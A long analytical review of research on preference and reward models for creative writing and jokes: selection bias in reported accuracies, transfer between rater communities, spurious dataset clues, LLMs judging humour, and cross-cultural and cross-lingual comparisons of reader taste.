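Chung and colleagues report 75.8% accuracy for individual readers and 67.7% for the majority, and conclude from this that individual taste is easier to model. The figures aren't comparable, however, because of how the researchers obtained them.

They trained each model in ten rounds, measured its accuracy on the test pairs after every round, and reported the best result. Each test had only ten pairs for an individual reader and about 200 for the majority. Chance raises the best score more on a small test. If a model guessed at random and its ten rounds were independent, its best score would average 74% on ten pairs but only 55% on 200.

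Each round continued from the last, so the rounds were not independent and the real effect must be smaller, though it could still be large. If the ten rounds were equivalent to only three independent attempts, a model with a true accuracy of 62% would appear to be about 75% accurate for individual readers and 65% accurate for the majority. The finding that 15 choices are enough to predict a reader with about 70% accuracy has the same weakness.

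The results for other methods fit this explanation. The two methods for which the researchers picked the best round did much better than the three for which they picked nothing.

| Method of predicting individual choices | Best of ten rounds picked on the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | Yes | 75.8% |
| Small neural network | Yes | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | No | 62.4% |
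| Language model with a written profile of the reader | No | 61.4% |
| Decision tree | No | 54.5% |

The fine-tuned model and the neural network are also more powerful than the rest, so some of their lead may be genuine. A third set of pairs, used only to pick the best round, would show how much of it is.

Whether the experiment shows that readers have distinct tastes depends on the true accuracy. With a kappa of 0.14, a model that isn't told who is choosing can predict at most about ½(1 + √0.14) = 69% of individual choices. A true accuracy of 75.8% would therefore be strong evidence that readers have distinct tastes and that a model can learn them from 90 choices. A model that has learned only what people in general like could reach 62%.

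Without any examples from the dataset, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted roughly 68% of the majority's choices, about as many as the fine-tuned model. An individual reader agreed with the majority of three about 79% of the time. If o4-mini was equally accurate on split and unanimous votes, it would have predicted about 0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21 = 60% of individual choices, only two points below logistic regression trained on the reader's own votes. In the figures free of the selection problem, the majority is easier to predict than the individual, and using a reader's own choices improves predictions only slightly.

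### A common core beneath the disagreement

The main objection to perspectivism is that readers may share much of their taste, and that studies like these hide it. If two passages are about equally good by a shared standard, readers can only choose between them by personal taste, so agreement will be low even among people who would all reject a bad story.

Experiments on psychological depth, a story's power to convey and arouse believable emotion, give this objection some support. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of stories by recent models. Their agreement was only 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement among earlier readers using the same criteria was about 0.72, but their set mixed human stories with the weaker AI stories of 2023, so quality varied much more. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier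 readers rated stories one at a time instead of choosing between two, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Other studies have also found high agreement. Spangher and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, in which judges agreed extremely closely about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators who compared stories from a newly trained model and a baseline reached a kappa of 0.55. They were also instructed to consider whether a story met the requirements of its prompt, which is less a matter of taste.

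People can also share a preference while disagreeing about ideas. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) grouped readers by how they understood kitsch, for example as excessive emotion or simply as bad art. The four groups disagreed about which stories were kitsch, but all enjoyed the AI's stories more than the human ones, choosing them 60% to 72% of the time. In a study by Chung and colleagues, 54 of 60 readers preferred the AI passages overall. The majority's choices favoured suspense and vivid imagery and went against repetition and fragmented sentences.

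Still, a common core doesn't rule out individual taste. One of the seven students in the psychological depth experiment preferred the stories from the newer reasoning models in 80% of pairs, while another preferred them in only 37%. The group's average was 55%. Chance alone would typically shift one reader's figure by about six points, so the first student's preference was almost certainly not due to chance.

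Readers may also perceive the same qualities in a story but value them differently. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists agreement of 0.52 to 0.57 among people rating how suspenseful sentences are. This is far above the 0.14 agreement among Chung and colleagues' readers on which passage they liked. In *Different routes to liking*, Mak, Faber and Willems (2022) asked 270 Dutch readers, mostly students, to rate literary stories for interest, sadness, suspense, amusement and beauty, and for how much they liked them. The relationship between these qualities and liking differed from reader to reader. Two people who both vote for a sad, suspenseful story may therefore disagree about one that is only sad, and their first votes would not reveal that difference.

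Whether readers differ in emphasis or in direction matters to a developer. If everyone likes suspense but some like it more, adding suspense without making anything else worse pleases everyone to some degree. If some readers dislike suspense, the same change makes the story worse for them. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) tested these possibilities on ten public datasets of judgments, including 11,067 people's ratings of up to 150 jokes each.

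Differences between the jokes explained only 8% of the variation in scores. About 32% came from some people giving higher ratings than others overall. The remaining 60% mixes personal taste with inconsistency, so it doesn't measure taste alone. In a dataset of smell ratings, the remainder was larger, at 68%, but a person's earlier ratings didn't help predict their later ones.

For jokes, a person's earlier ratings did improve predictions. Predictions based on other people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the person's actual ratings. This rose to 0.38 when the model was given 20 of the person's own ratings and to 0.40 when it was given 50. These results are firmer evidence of learnable individual taste than Chung and colleagues' 75.8%, because Higashi tested the model on ratings it had not been given, from people it had not been trained on. Allowing people's tastes to differ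 in direction as well as emphasis improved the predictions only slightly. Higashi cautions that the estimates for each person were unstable, so the analysis may have missed some people with opposite tastes.

Differences in direction were clearer for paintings. In one sample, 28% of people leaned the opposite way from the majority in their preference between abstract and figurative art. Preferences ran continuously from one extreme to the other, so the 28% were not a separate group. The lay and expert clusters should be treated with caution too, because a clustering program can divide a continuous range into two groups.

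How much people disagreed also depended on who was rating. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated some of the same paintings, far fewer had tastes opposed to their group's. The two samples differed in culture, age and recruitment, and Higashi couldn't tell which of these mattered.

Bourdieu's account suggests that social categories should predict taste reasonably well. In Higashi's data on paintings, a person's earlier ratings revealed a good deal about how much they liked abstract art but nothing useful about their age, sex or declared interest in art. That test did not include education or class, the categories Bourdieu cared about most. A developer dividing up an audience would probably find a few of each reader's ratings more useful than their age or sex.

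## Whether a model trained on one readership predicts another's choices

New votes are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer who has votes from one group of readers would like to use them for others. Whether that works depends on transfer, which is how well a model trained on one group predicts another group's choices. The evidence so far is mixed. The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on experts' edits predicted the public's votes no better than chance, while the LitBench reward model predicted crowd workers' choices with modest success.

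### How to read a transfer score

A fair test measures the model's accuracy on the new audience, its accuracy on the audience it was trained on, and how much readers within each audience agree. Accuracy on the original audience shows whether the model learned anything that could transfer. Agreement limits how accurate any model can be, since no model can reliably predict the votes of readers who split evenly.

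Suppose the new audience divides in the same proportion on every pair of texts, and a share b of its readers vote for the majority's favourite. If a model picks that favourite in a share s of the pairs, its accuracy on individual votes is

accuracy = s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

A transfer score of 60% then fits very different situations.

| How the new audience splits | Kappa within the audience | Pairs where the model picks the favourite | Accuracy on individual votes |
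|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 100% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 0.16 | 75% | 60% |
| 80 to 20 | 0.36 | 67% | 60% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 62.5% | 60% |

A model that correctly predicts 60% of readers' choices is picking the more popular text every time if readers split 60 to 40 on each pair, but if they split 90 to 10, it is picking the less popular text in three pairs out of eight. Agreement in real audiences covers much of this range, from a kappa of 0.08 among Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers to 0.41 among their experts.

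Poor training can also look like a difference in taste. Suppose two audiences have the same preferences, and readers in each split 80 to 20 on every pair. A model that has seen too few votes and picks the majority's favourite in only 70% of pairs will correctly predict 62% of individual votes in both audiences. A developer who tested it only on the new audience might mistake the low score for a difference in taste.

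High scores can also be misleading. Almost any two audiences will prefer a finished story to an incoherent one, so a test full of such pairs would hide real differences in taste.

Many studies don't report how often readers agree with each other. The accuracy of a model trained on the new audience's own votes can partly substitute for that figure, because it sets a lower limit on how predictable the audience is. If that model scores 70% and a model trained on another audience scores 60%, the second model has half the first one's lead over guessing, which would score 50%. Accuracy also depends on the kind of vote, since totals of many people's votes are easier to predict than one person's choice.

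### Three pools of joke raters

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested transfer between three sets of joke preferences: up- and downvotes on Reddit, judgments by paid assessors recruited through the data-labeling company Scale AI, and comparisons from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare jokes by different language models. The arena data contain 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions.

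The researchers wanted a predictor whose reasons people could inspect, so they described jokes by a short list of features. They began by asking a language model for seven to ten short descriptions of how the two jokes in each training pair differed. This produced several thousand descriptions. A clustering program grouped similar ones, and the researchers dropped the small groups and merged duplicates, which left 17 features:

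- clear punchline
- purposeful wordplay
- widely understood references
- natural dialogue
- subtlety
- avoidance of cliché
- fresh perspective
- exaggeration
- subverted expectations
- character-driven humour
- economy of words
- self-deprecation
- satire
- human qualities in non-human things
- clever analogies
- memorable imagery
- dark humour

A language model then compared the two jokes in each pair on every feature, giving a score from 0 (joke B fits the description better) to 1 (joke A fits better). In one example, joke A is about someone who knows every digit of pi but forgets the order, and joke B is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. The model gave 0 for wordplay and 0.95 for subverted expectations. A regression used these scores to predict which joke people preferred, first discarding features that added little and then estimating weights for the rest.

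The table shows how often each predictor matched people's choices. The figures in brackets give an imported model's lead over guessing as a share of the local model's lead.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% (14%) | 51% (4%) |
| Paid assessors | 72% (67%) | 64% | 66% (59%) |
| Arena | 61% (33%) | 61% (79%) | 77% |

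A model trained on the arena's votes predicts them 77% of the time, so disorderly voting does not explain the Reddit model's failure there. The paid assessors' choices are harder to predict, and even a model trained on them scores only 64%. The arena model scores 61% on both the assessors and Reddit. This is a stronger result on the assessors, where it is three points behind the model trained on their choices, than on Reddit, where it is 22 points behind.

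The regression kept several features across the datasets, including clear punchlines and subverted expectations. Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that taste in jokes partly transfers between communities and is partly specific to each. But they don't name the community-specific features, so a developer can't tell from the paper what to change for a new audience.

They also ran a version that scored each joke separately and compared the totals. Its transfer scores averaged 51%, compared with about 60% for the paired version, and the researchers take this as a sign that comparisons capture something more stable than separate scores. But the separate-scoring version was only 63%, 58% and 45% accurate on the audiences it was trained on, so it had learned little that could transfer.

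In a third version, a language model chose the better joke without using the features. It matched people's choices 41% of the time on Reddit, 32% on the assessors and 37% on the arena. Random guessing would score 50%, and a judge that is right 32% of the time would be right 68% of the time if its answers were reversed. Scores this low probably reflect how the test counted answers more than they reflect taste. The test may, for instance, have treated unclear answers as errors.

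The researchers later used the arena's preferences to choose jokes for a competition with new human judges. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. This is encouraging evidence that the preferences transfer to new judges, but the system picked each winning joke from 50 written by strong models, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the choosing and how much from the writing.

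### Different jokes as well as different raters

The assessor model scores 72% on Reddit, but the Reddit model scores only 52% on the assessors. A difference in taste can't explain this 20-point gap by itself, because if two audiences judge the same pairs of jokes, their majorities disagree equally often whichever audience the model was trained on. The assessor model also does better on Reddit than on the assessors who trained it, which suggests that Reddit's vote totals are easier to predict than the assessors' choices.

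The bracketed figures partly correct for that, but the imbalance remains, at 67% in one direction and 14% in the other. The most likely remaining cause is that the three pools judged different jokes. Reddit's jokes were posted by its users, the assessors' were a mixture of human and machine jokes, and the arena's were all one-liners by language models. A feature can't affect the votes if it hardly varies among the jokes being judged. For example, a model trained on one-liners has little chance to learn how much people enjoy a long build-up.

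The voting also differed, because the arena let visitors answer that both jokes were good or both were bad. Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded those answers and kept only the votes where a visitor had a preference, which probably makes the arena look more predictable. They give no figures for agreement within any of the three pools.

Joke detection can show how much differences between texts alone affect transfer, because a detector only decides whether a text is meant to be funny and doesn't have to predict anyone's preference. *You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) tested how well detectors transfer between humour datasets. According to a later study of joke types, *One Joke to Rule them All?* (Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, 2025), that study and others like it did not test detectors on types of humour missing from their training.

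Turgeman and colleagues trained two small language models from 2023 on one type of humor at a time: humorous product questions from Amazon, satirical headlines, one-liners, and dad jokes from Reddit. The results below are for Mistral 7B, which performed better.

| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91% | 62% | 75% | 72% |
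| Dad jokes | 69% | 94% | 68% | 71% |
| Headlines | 65% | 56% | 97% | 62% |
| One-liners | 64% | 51% | 67% | 95% |

The detector trained on dad jokes scores 71% on one-liners, while the one trained on one-liners scores 51% on dad jokes. This is another 20-point gap, in a task that doesn't involve any audience's taste.

Turgeman and colleagues suggest that dad jokes cover a wider range of humour, so a model learns more from them and has more trouble learning to detect them from other types. Another possible explanation is the choice of unfunny examples. For one-liners, these were news headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences, which a detector can reject by their style. For dad jokes, they were real jokes that a language model had rewritten to remove the humour. One asks why milk containers can't move and answers that they lack appendages, where the original had a pun on "lactose". To reject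 it, a detector has to recognise that the pun is missing, which it would not learn from rejecting headlines.

In the same study, training on two or three types of humour instead of one, with the total held at 5,000 examples, raised average accuracy on unseen types by about two to four points, though not on dad jokes. Mixing several rater pools might help a preference model in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

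### Clues that work only at home

Models can also learn patterns that predict votes in one dataset for reasons unrelated to taste. These patterns raise accuracy only on that dataset, so they make two audiences' tastes look more different than they are.

Spangher and colleagues found suspect clues in *CreativePreferences*, their collection of existing judgments. Their model of votes on the forum r/Jokes had an AUC of 0.747, where guessing gives 0.5. After they corrected for 58 of these clues, its AUC fell to 0.641. One of the strongest clues was how closely a joke resembled material already in circulation. The Reddit model in the three-pool test could have learned a similar clue through its features for cliché and freshness, and that clue would be of little use on new jokes written by machines.

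A more extreme case comes from their work on the *New Yorker* caption contest, which compared the magazine's finalists with other captions that the crowd had rated highly. An early model separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, because the finalists had typographic quotation marks and the others did not. After a first correction, punctuation still helped identify the finalists. About 85% of them ended in a full stop, compared with 69% of the other captions, and 1.6% used an exclamation mark, compared with 12%. After they made the formatting uniform and removed 38 other clues, the AUC was 0.521, close to chance.

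Hessel and colleagues found that a model could predict the editors' choices fairly well from the wording alone. Part of the apparent house style in that test may have come from copy-editing.

### What 317 million judgments add

Caption votes make up little or none of the 317 million judgments in *CreativePreferences*, although the caption dataset that Zhang and colleagues released has a similar number of ratings, 284 million. The entries in the main inventory add up to about 317 million without any captions, and Spangher and colleagues left captions out of all their main results.

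About 219 million of the judgments are reactions to news outlets' tweets, and another 76 million are votes on Reddit jokes. Followers of serial novels on the website RoyalRoad account for 12 million and votes on r/WritingPrompts stories for 5.7 million. Jokes and fiction together make up about 30% of the total. Most of the 42 tasks concern coding, mathematics, law, academic research or journalism.

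The paper's main question is how far people's preferences can be put into words. This matters for transfer because a developer can check a written criterion with a new audience, but can discover an unwritten preference only by collecting votes. The researchers calculate the share that fits into words from the scores of their criteria-only model and the full model trained on votes:

share in words = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

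For stories on r/WritingPrompts, the share is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%. The reported share is 85% or more in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks can fall outside these ranges, as the r/WritingPrompts stories do.

The shares are only approximate. For jokes on Reddit, the researchers report about 85%, but in a later analysis they refitted the criteria model and got an AUC of 0.677, against 0.747 for the full model. That is 72% of the full model's performance above chance. A difference of a few points of AUC can therefore nearly double the share that written criteria seem unable to capture. Language models also proposed or collected the criteria and applied them to the texts, so the shares reflect what current models can do with written standards, and a good editor's own list might capture more.

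For each task, two people read 50 texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria-based score. In 62% of them, they could point to a reason in the text, most often clear writing or a twist. Both are easy to name, but a judge applying a written rule can still miss a good twist.

### Whether criteria carry over between communities

Spangher and colleagues also looked at whether different groups rely on the same criteria. The cleanest comparison comes from academic papers, because the same 2,202 papers had both prize results and citation counts. The researchers ranked 171 measures by how well each predicted prizes, and again by how well each predicted citations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62), where 1 would mean the same order. The difference between the rankings can't come from the texts, which were identical, but some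 of it will be random error because each measure's predictive power is an estimate.

Readers, magazine editors and publishers choose from the same kind of serial on RoyalRoad. The full model predicted which serials gained many followers with an AUC of 0.699. Written criteria had an AUC of 0.624 for the editors' picks, though there were only 26, and 0.566 for serials that appeared to have won a commercial deal. A deal depends on much that isn't in the opening chapters, so a model could score lower on publishers' choices than on readers' even if it had learned both groups' tastes equally well.

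Researchers compared nine Reddit forums using posts that moderators had removed or kept, with the same written criteria for every forum. In one test they fitted a single set of weights to a group of forums, and in another they fitted separate weights to each forum.

| Forums | One set of weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five humour forums | 0.714 | 0.727 to 0.802 |
| Four long-form forums | 0.606 | 0.696 to 0.837 |

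Separate weights for each forum were better than one shared set in every forum, and much better in most of the long-form ones. These include r/books, the horror forum r/nosleep and two forums for fans of *Game of Thrones* and the novels it is based on. Their moderators appear to care about different things, so one set of weights suits none of them well. But these differences may not reflect literary taste, because moderators enforce written rules, such as bans on off-topic posts, and the posts also differed from forum to forum.

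Dividing a single forum's stories by genre gave the opposite result. On r/WritingPrompts, one set of weights had an average AUC of 0.653 within nine genres, while separate weights for each genre averaged 0.645. The separate weights probably did slightly worse because each set had fewer stories to learn from. A developer looking for audiences with different standards might therefore do better to start with separate communities than with genres inside one.

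Neither comparison strictly tests transfer, because the researchers refitted the weights for each community. Applying the r/books weights unchanged to r/nosleep would show how much predictive accuracy a developer loses by using another community's votes.

### Five models play a card game

General-purpose language models offer another kind of test, since nobody trained them on the audience in question. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five such models play *Cards Against Humanity*, a deliberately offensive party game. Players on the game's experimental website see a sentence with a blank and choose the funniest of ten cards to fill it. The researchers sampled 4,947 rounds that had taken a player 10 to 120 seconds, and gave each round to every model twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

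The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice, and Claude was the most accurate. Under the assumptions used earlier for the ten-caption test, that range corresponds to choosing correctly in roughly 55% to 62% of pairs.

Two simple methods did better. Always picking the card that other players had chosen most often, regardless of the sentence, matched 19.1% of choices. A program trained on 84,110 rounds, with every identifiable test player removed, matched 19.8%. So the players share some taste, because some players' choices help predict those of others.

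The program's score is also a better benchmark than 100%. The best language model's lead over guessing was about four-fifths as large as the program's, and the weakest model's was about a third as large. The highest achievable score may be well above 19.8%, but nobody can calculate how often two players would agree because each round records only one player's choice.

Pairs of models chose the same card 21% to 45% of the time, far more often than they matched the players. Fettach and colleagues see signs of a shared sense of humour that differs from people's. They attribute part of the agreement to the models' preference for certain positions in the list and certain topics. Position can't explain the agreement, though, because the choices they compared came from differently shuffled lists. A model that always favours the third card would therefore agree with the others less often.

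Topic is a better explanation. Cards about the body made up 31% to 40% of the choices of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% of the players' choices. Cards about politics and society made up 6% to 8% of the choices of all five models, compared with 14% of the players' choices.

Developers who replace readers with a panel of AI judges could mistake the judges' agreement for reliable taste, even when the audience would choose something else. Using a single player's choice exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because one person's pick involves more chance than a model's repeated preference. When the models saw the same cards in a new order, they repeated their own choice 50% to 63% of the time, and nobody knows how often a player would.

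The study also compared how well the models matched players grouped by their optional answers about gender, sexual orientation, race, politics, country and US state. The models matched all the groups about equally well. This counts against the idea that the low average scores hide a close match with one group's sense of humour, such as that of conservatives or women.

The evidence is weak because the researchers could link only 2,437 rounds to a player, and those came from 824 people, about three rounds each. Two groups of 100 players would supply about 300 rounds apiece. With so few rounds, a model's accuracy would have to differ by roughly six points between the groups to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models.

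Even with more players, equal accuracy would not prove that two groups have the same taste, because a model could match each group's choices 15% of the time while the groups preferred quite different cards. A direct test would compare the groups' choices with each other. The website's records might allow this if enough players answered the survey. After filtering, the records cover 107,562 rounds, in which each card appeared about 520 times on average.

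## Evidence from other languages and cultures

Most research on preference models for creative writing uses English texts, and many of the readers who judge them live in the United States or Britain. Even the users of two English-language joke websites can have different preferences, so readers in different countries might disagree more, but few researchers have tested this on jokes or fiction.

### How to compare readers in different cultures

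A convincing test would have readers in several cultures judge the same texts. A researcher would then train a separate reward model on each culture's votes and test it on the other cultures' votes. If a model trained on Brazilian votes predicted Indian votes almost as well as one trained on Indian votes, the two audiences would share most of the taste that a model can learn.

Comparing how readers of different languages judge the same texts usually requires translation, and puns rarely work in translation. A Mexican reader who dislikes a translated American joke may be reacting to the translation. Translating in both directions would help, because each audience would then judge both originals and translations. Researchers could also avoid translation by comparing readers in countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Spain, or India and the United States.

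Two audiences with the same taste can appear to differ if a study samples too few readers from each. Suppose two countries have identical taste, and the readers in each agree with one another as little as Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers did. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the two countries' averages would correlate at only about 0.63 with 20 readers per country, and at about 0.95 with 200. Researchers therefore need to know how closely two panels from the same country agree before they attribute a disagreement between countries to culture.

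### The same answers in five countries

The survey closest to this design concerns values, not writing. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Professionals translated 60 chatbot prompts and their answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four answers to each, for about 300,000 choices in all.

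The prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, including help with writing, but the researchers selected most of the answers to express different values. In their example, a user is struggling with a loss, and one answer offers the support of faith while another says that healing takes time. A choice between them shows whether someone wants a religious or a secular reply, but not which of two poems they would enjoy.

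In every country, most people's choices averaged close to the balanced answers, but a substantial number of people leaned clearly one way or the other. Nationality would therefore leave much of a person's preference unexplained. The same could be true of literary taste, in which case a model trained on a national average would suit many people in that country poorly.

The researchers did not use the survey to test whether one country's votes predict another's. In their training experiments, a judge based on GPT-4o chose the preferred answers, so the results show only whether a model can learn a given set of values.

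The experiments show how the choice of candidate texts can hide a difference between cultures. The researchers sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of a model's sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this share to 60%. Fine-tuning on the ordinary answers barely moved a model towards the chosen values, while fine-tuning on the diverse ones produced answers that the judge preferred to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time.

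Fiction could have the same problem. If all four stories follow an American pattern, Indian readers may vote like American readers even if they would have preferred a different kind of story.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The main text of their paper gives no separate results for creative prompts, and the instructions would have encouraged other subjects. Participants who wrote their own prompts were told to discuss something that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics, according to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset about values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a researcher could search these for requests for stories or jokes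 that were judged in several countries.

The earlier PRISM dataset is less useful for this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from many countries and concentrated on controversial and value-laden conversations. Only one person judged each prompt, so separating out the creative prompts would not show how readers from two cultures judge the same text. According to *PLURAL*, the participants also came overwhelmingly from Western countries.

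### English and Chinese writing preferences

WritingPreferenceBench covers creative writing, but its English and Chinese readers judged different texts. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models write in 51 categories, from poetry and Chinese martial-arts fiction to advertisements and product manuals. Four annotators judged the English texts and seven the Chinese ones, scoring each from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores were at least one point apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

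The researchers wanted to know whether reward models could recognise good writing when neither text in a pair contained obvious mistakes, so they removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. They also removed pairs that differed greatly in length.

The matching for length was looser than that description suggests. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. The difference in length within a pair must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 1,802 − 593 = 1,209. Some pairs differed a good deal in length, and a model might have used this to predict which text was preferred.

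The researchers tested standard reward models, which output only a score, and models that write out their reasoning first. The table shows how often each picked the preferred text.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
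| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The standard models average 52.7% across the two languages, which Ying and colleagues treat as no better than guessing. That is fair for the average but not for every model, since RM-Mistral-7B scores 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing may require explicit reasoning, because the best reasoning model scored 81.8%, compared with the 52.7% average. Comparing averages reduces the lead from 29 points to 12, since the three reasoning models average 64.6%. General-purpose language models that reason before answering did not do well. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The best reasoning model's training data may explain its success better than its reasoning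 does.

The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B almost certainly contain a copying error. They are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other, although the models come from different developers. Leaving out one of these results would raise the standard models' average to 53.5%, and leaving out both would raise it to 54.7%. The error matters more to the paper's claim that larger standard models do no better than smaller ones, because Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is the only large standard model tested.

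The paper also describes dramatic failures in particular genres, such as AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost all the published scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contained only 11 pairs and that the model got two right. Random guessing would score that low or lower about 3% of the time. With 21 models tested, and apparently just as few pairs for Chinese scripts, chance alone could easily produce one or two scores this low.

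These scores don't show whether English and Chinese readers have different tastes. The English prompts avoided references to any one culture, while the Chinese prompts followed Mandarin conventions. The annotators trained for eight hours, including practice on 50 examples with agreed scores, and bilingual experts checked that the standards were equivalent in both languages. These precautions make the benchmark fairer to the models, but they would also tend to remove any cultural differences in taste from the scores.

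Of the 14 general-purpose language models tested as judges, 12 were more accurate on the English pairs than on the Chinese pairs. Their average accuracy was 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. This is surprising because the Chinese pairs had a wider gap in quality scores, which should have made them easier to judge. The median scores were 3 for the preferred text and 1 for the rejected one in Chinese, compared with 3 and 2 in English.

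The models may have learned less about what Chinese readers value, but the texts or the annotators could also explain the gap. Ying and colleagues see no consistent pattern and suspect that the models' training data covers the two languages unevenly. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by having each panel judge translations of the other panel's pairs.

### Jokes in three languages

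A joke-writing contest in 2026 collected votes from a much wider public. In SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), systems had to write jokes about a news headline or jokes containing two words that rarely appear together, with separate contests in English, Spanish and Chinese. Voters saw two systems' jokes for the same headline or words and chose the funnier one.

According to the results page for MWAHAHA, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid annotators from Prolific. The organiser Chiruzzo (2026) reminded entrants in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* that they could not vote in the final round. The results page does not break the voters down by language or country, so the people who judged the Spanish jokes could have been mostly Mexicans, Spaniards or Uruguayans, whose senses of humour may differ.

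Tikhonov and Ivanov entered SemEval-2026 Task 1 with jokes chosen by the preferences of their Humor Arena's visitors, and took two first places and one second place. The contest gave systems the same rank when their ratings were too close to separate statistically, so these results may be weaker evidence than they seem that the arena's taste carries over to other languages. Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) list the ratings for the leading systems, including their own, RAGthoven, in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*.

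| System | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov's system | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 of 33 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 21 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a system rated d points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system would therefore beat the simple Gemini prompt about 44% of the time in English, 43% in Spanish and 54% in Chinese. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gemini prompt, which was the organisers' baseline, tied for first place in every part of the contest, and that most of the elaborate systems that scored higher led by margins too small to be conclusive.

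The contest provides little evidence about whether the arena's taste transfers to other languages. Tikhonov and Ivanov scored jokes on the same 17 features in all three languages, and the results show only that this did not ruin the Spanish or Chinese jokes. Testing whether it improved them would require voters to compare the chosen jokes with random ones from the same candidates.

RAGthoven relied even more clearly on English humour. Šuppa and colleagues wrote all its instructions in English and gave it a library of 98 jokes, mostly from English sources. It finished 36 points behind Gemini in English, 8 behind in Chinese and 42 ahead in Spanish. If an English sense of humour were a serious handicap elsewhere, it should have done worse against Gemini in Spanish and Chinese than in English. But all these differences are within the margin of error, and Šuppa and colleagues warn that their system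 may still have favoured English kinds of joke.

Each rating is relative to the other entries in the same language, so we can't tell from them which language had the funniest jokes. RAGthoven's 1182 in Spanish means that it did well against 15 other systems, but Spanish speakers didn't necessarily enjoy its jokes more than English speakers did.

### Russian jokes and Japanese comedy

The *CleanComedy* dataset (Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues, 2024) also covers two languages without comparing their audiences. Five volunteers rated each of 1,000 English jokes and 1,000 Russian jokes from 1 to 5 through the messaging app Telegram, but the jokes in the two languages were different.

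The filtering may also have removed many of the jokes that the audiences would have rated differently. To avoid offensive material, the researchers excluded political jokes and whole groups of jokes about subjects such as religion, nations and officers, so the ratings can't show whether English and Russian speakers differ in their taste for political humour.

In a further test, at least three people rated each of 100 jokes from several sources. GPT-4o's English jokes averaged 3.02, about the same as the 2.96 for human jokes from the filtered collection. Its Russian jokes averaged 2.38, well below the 2.84 for human ones. GPT-4o may write worse jokes in Russian, or Russian raters may like its style less. Asking bilingual raters to rate translations of the same jokes would help decide between these explanations.

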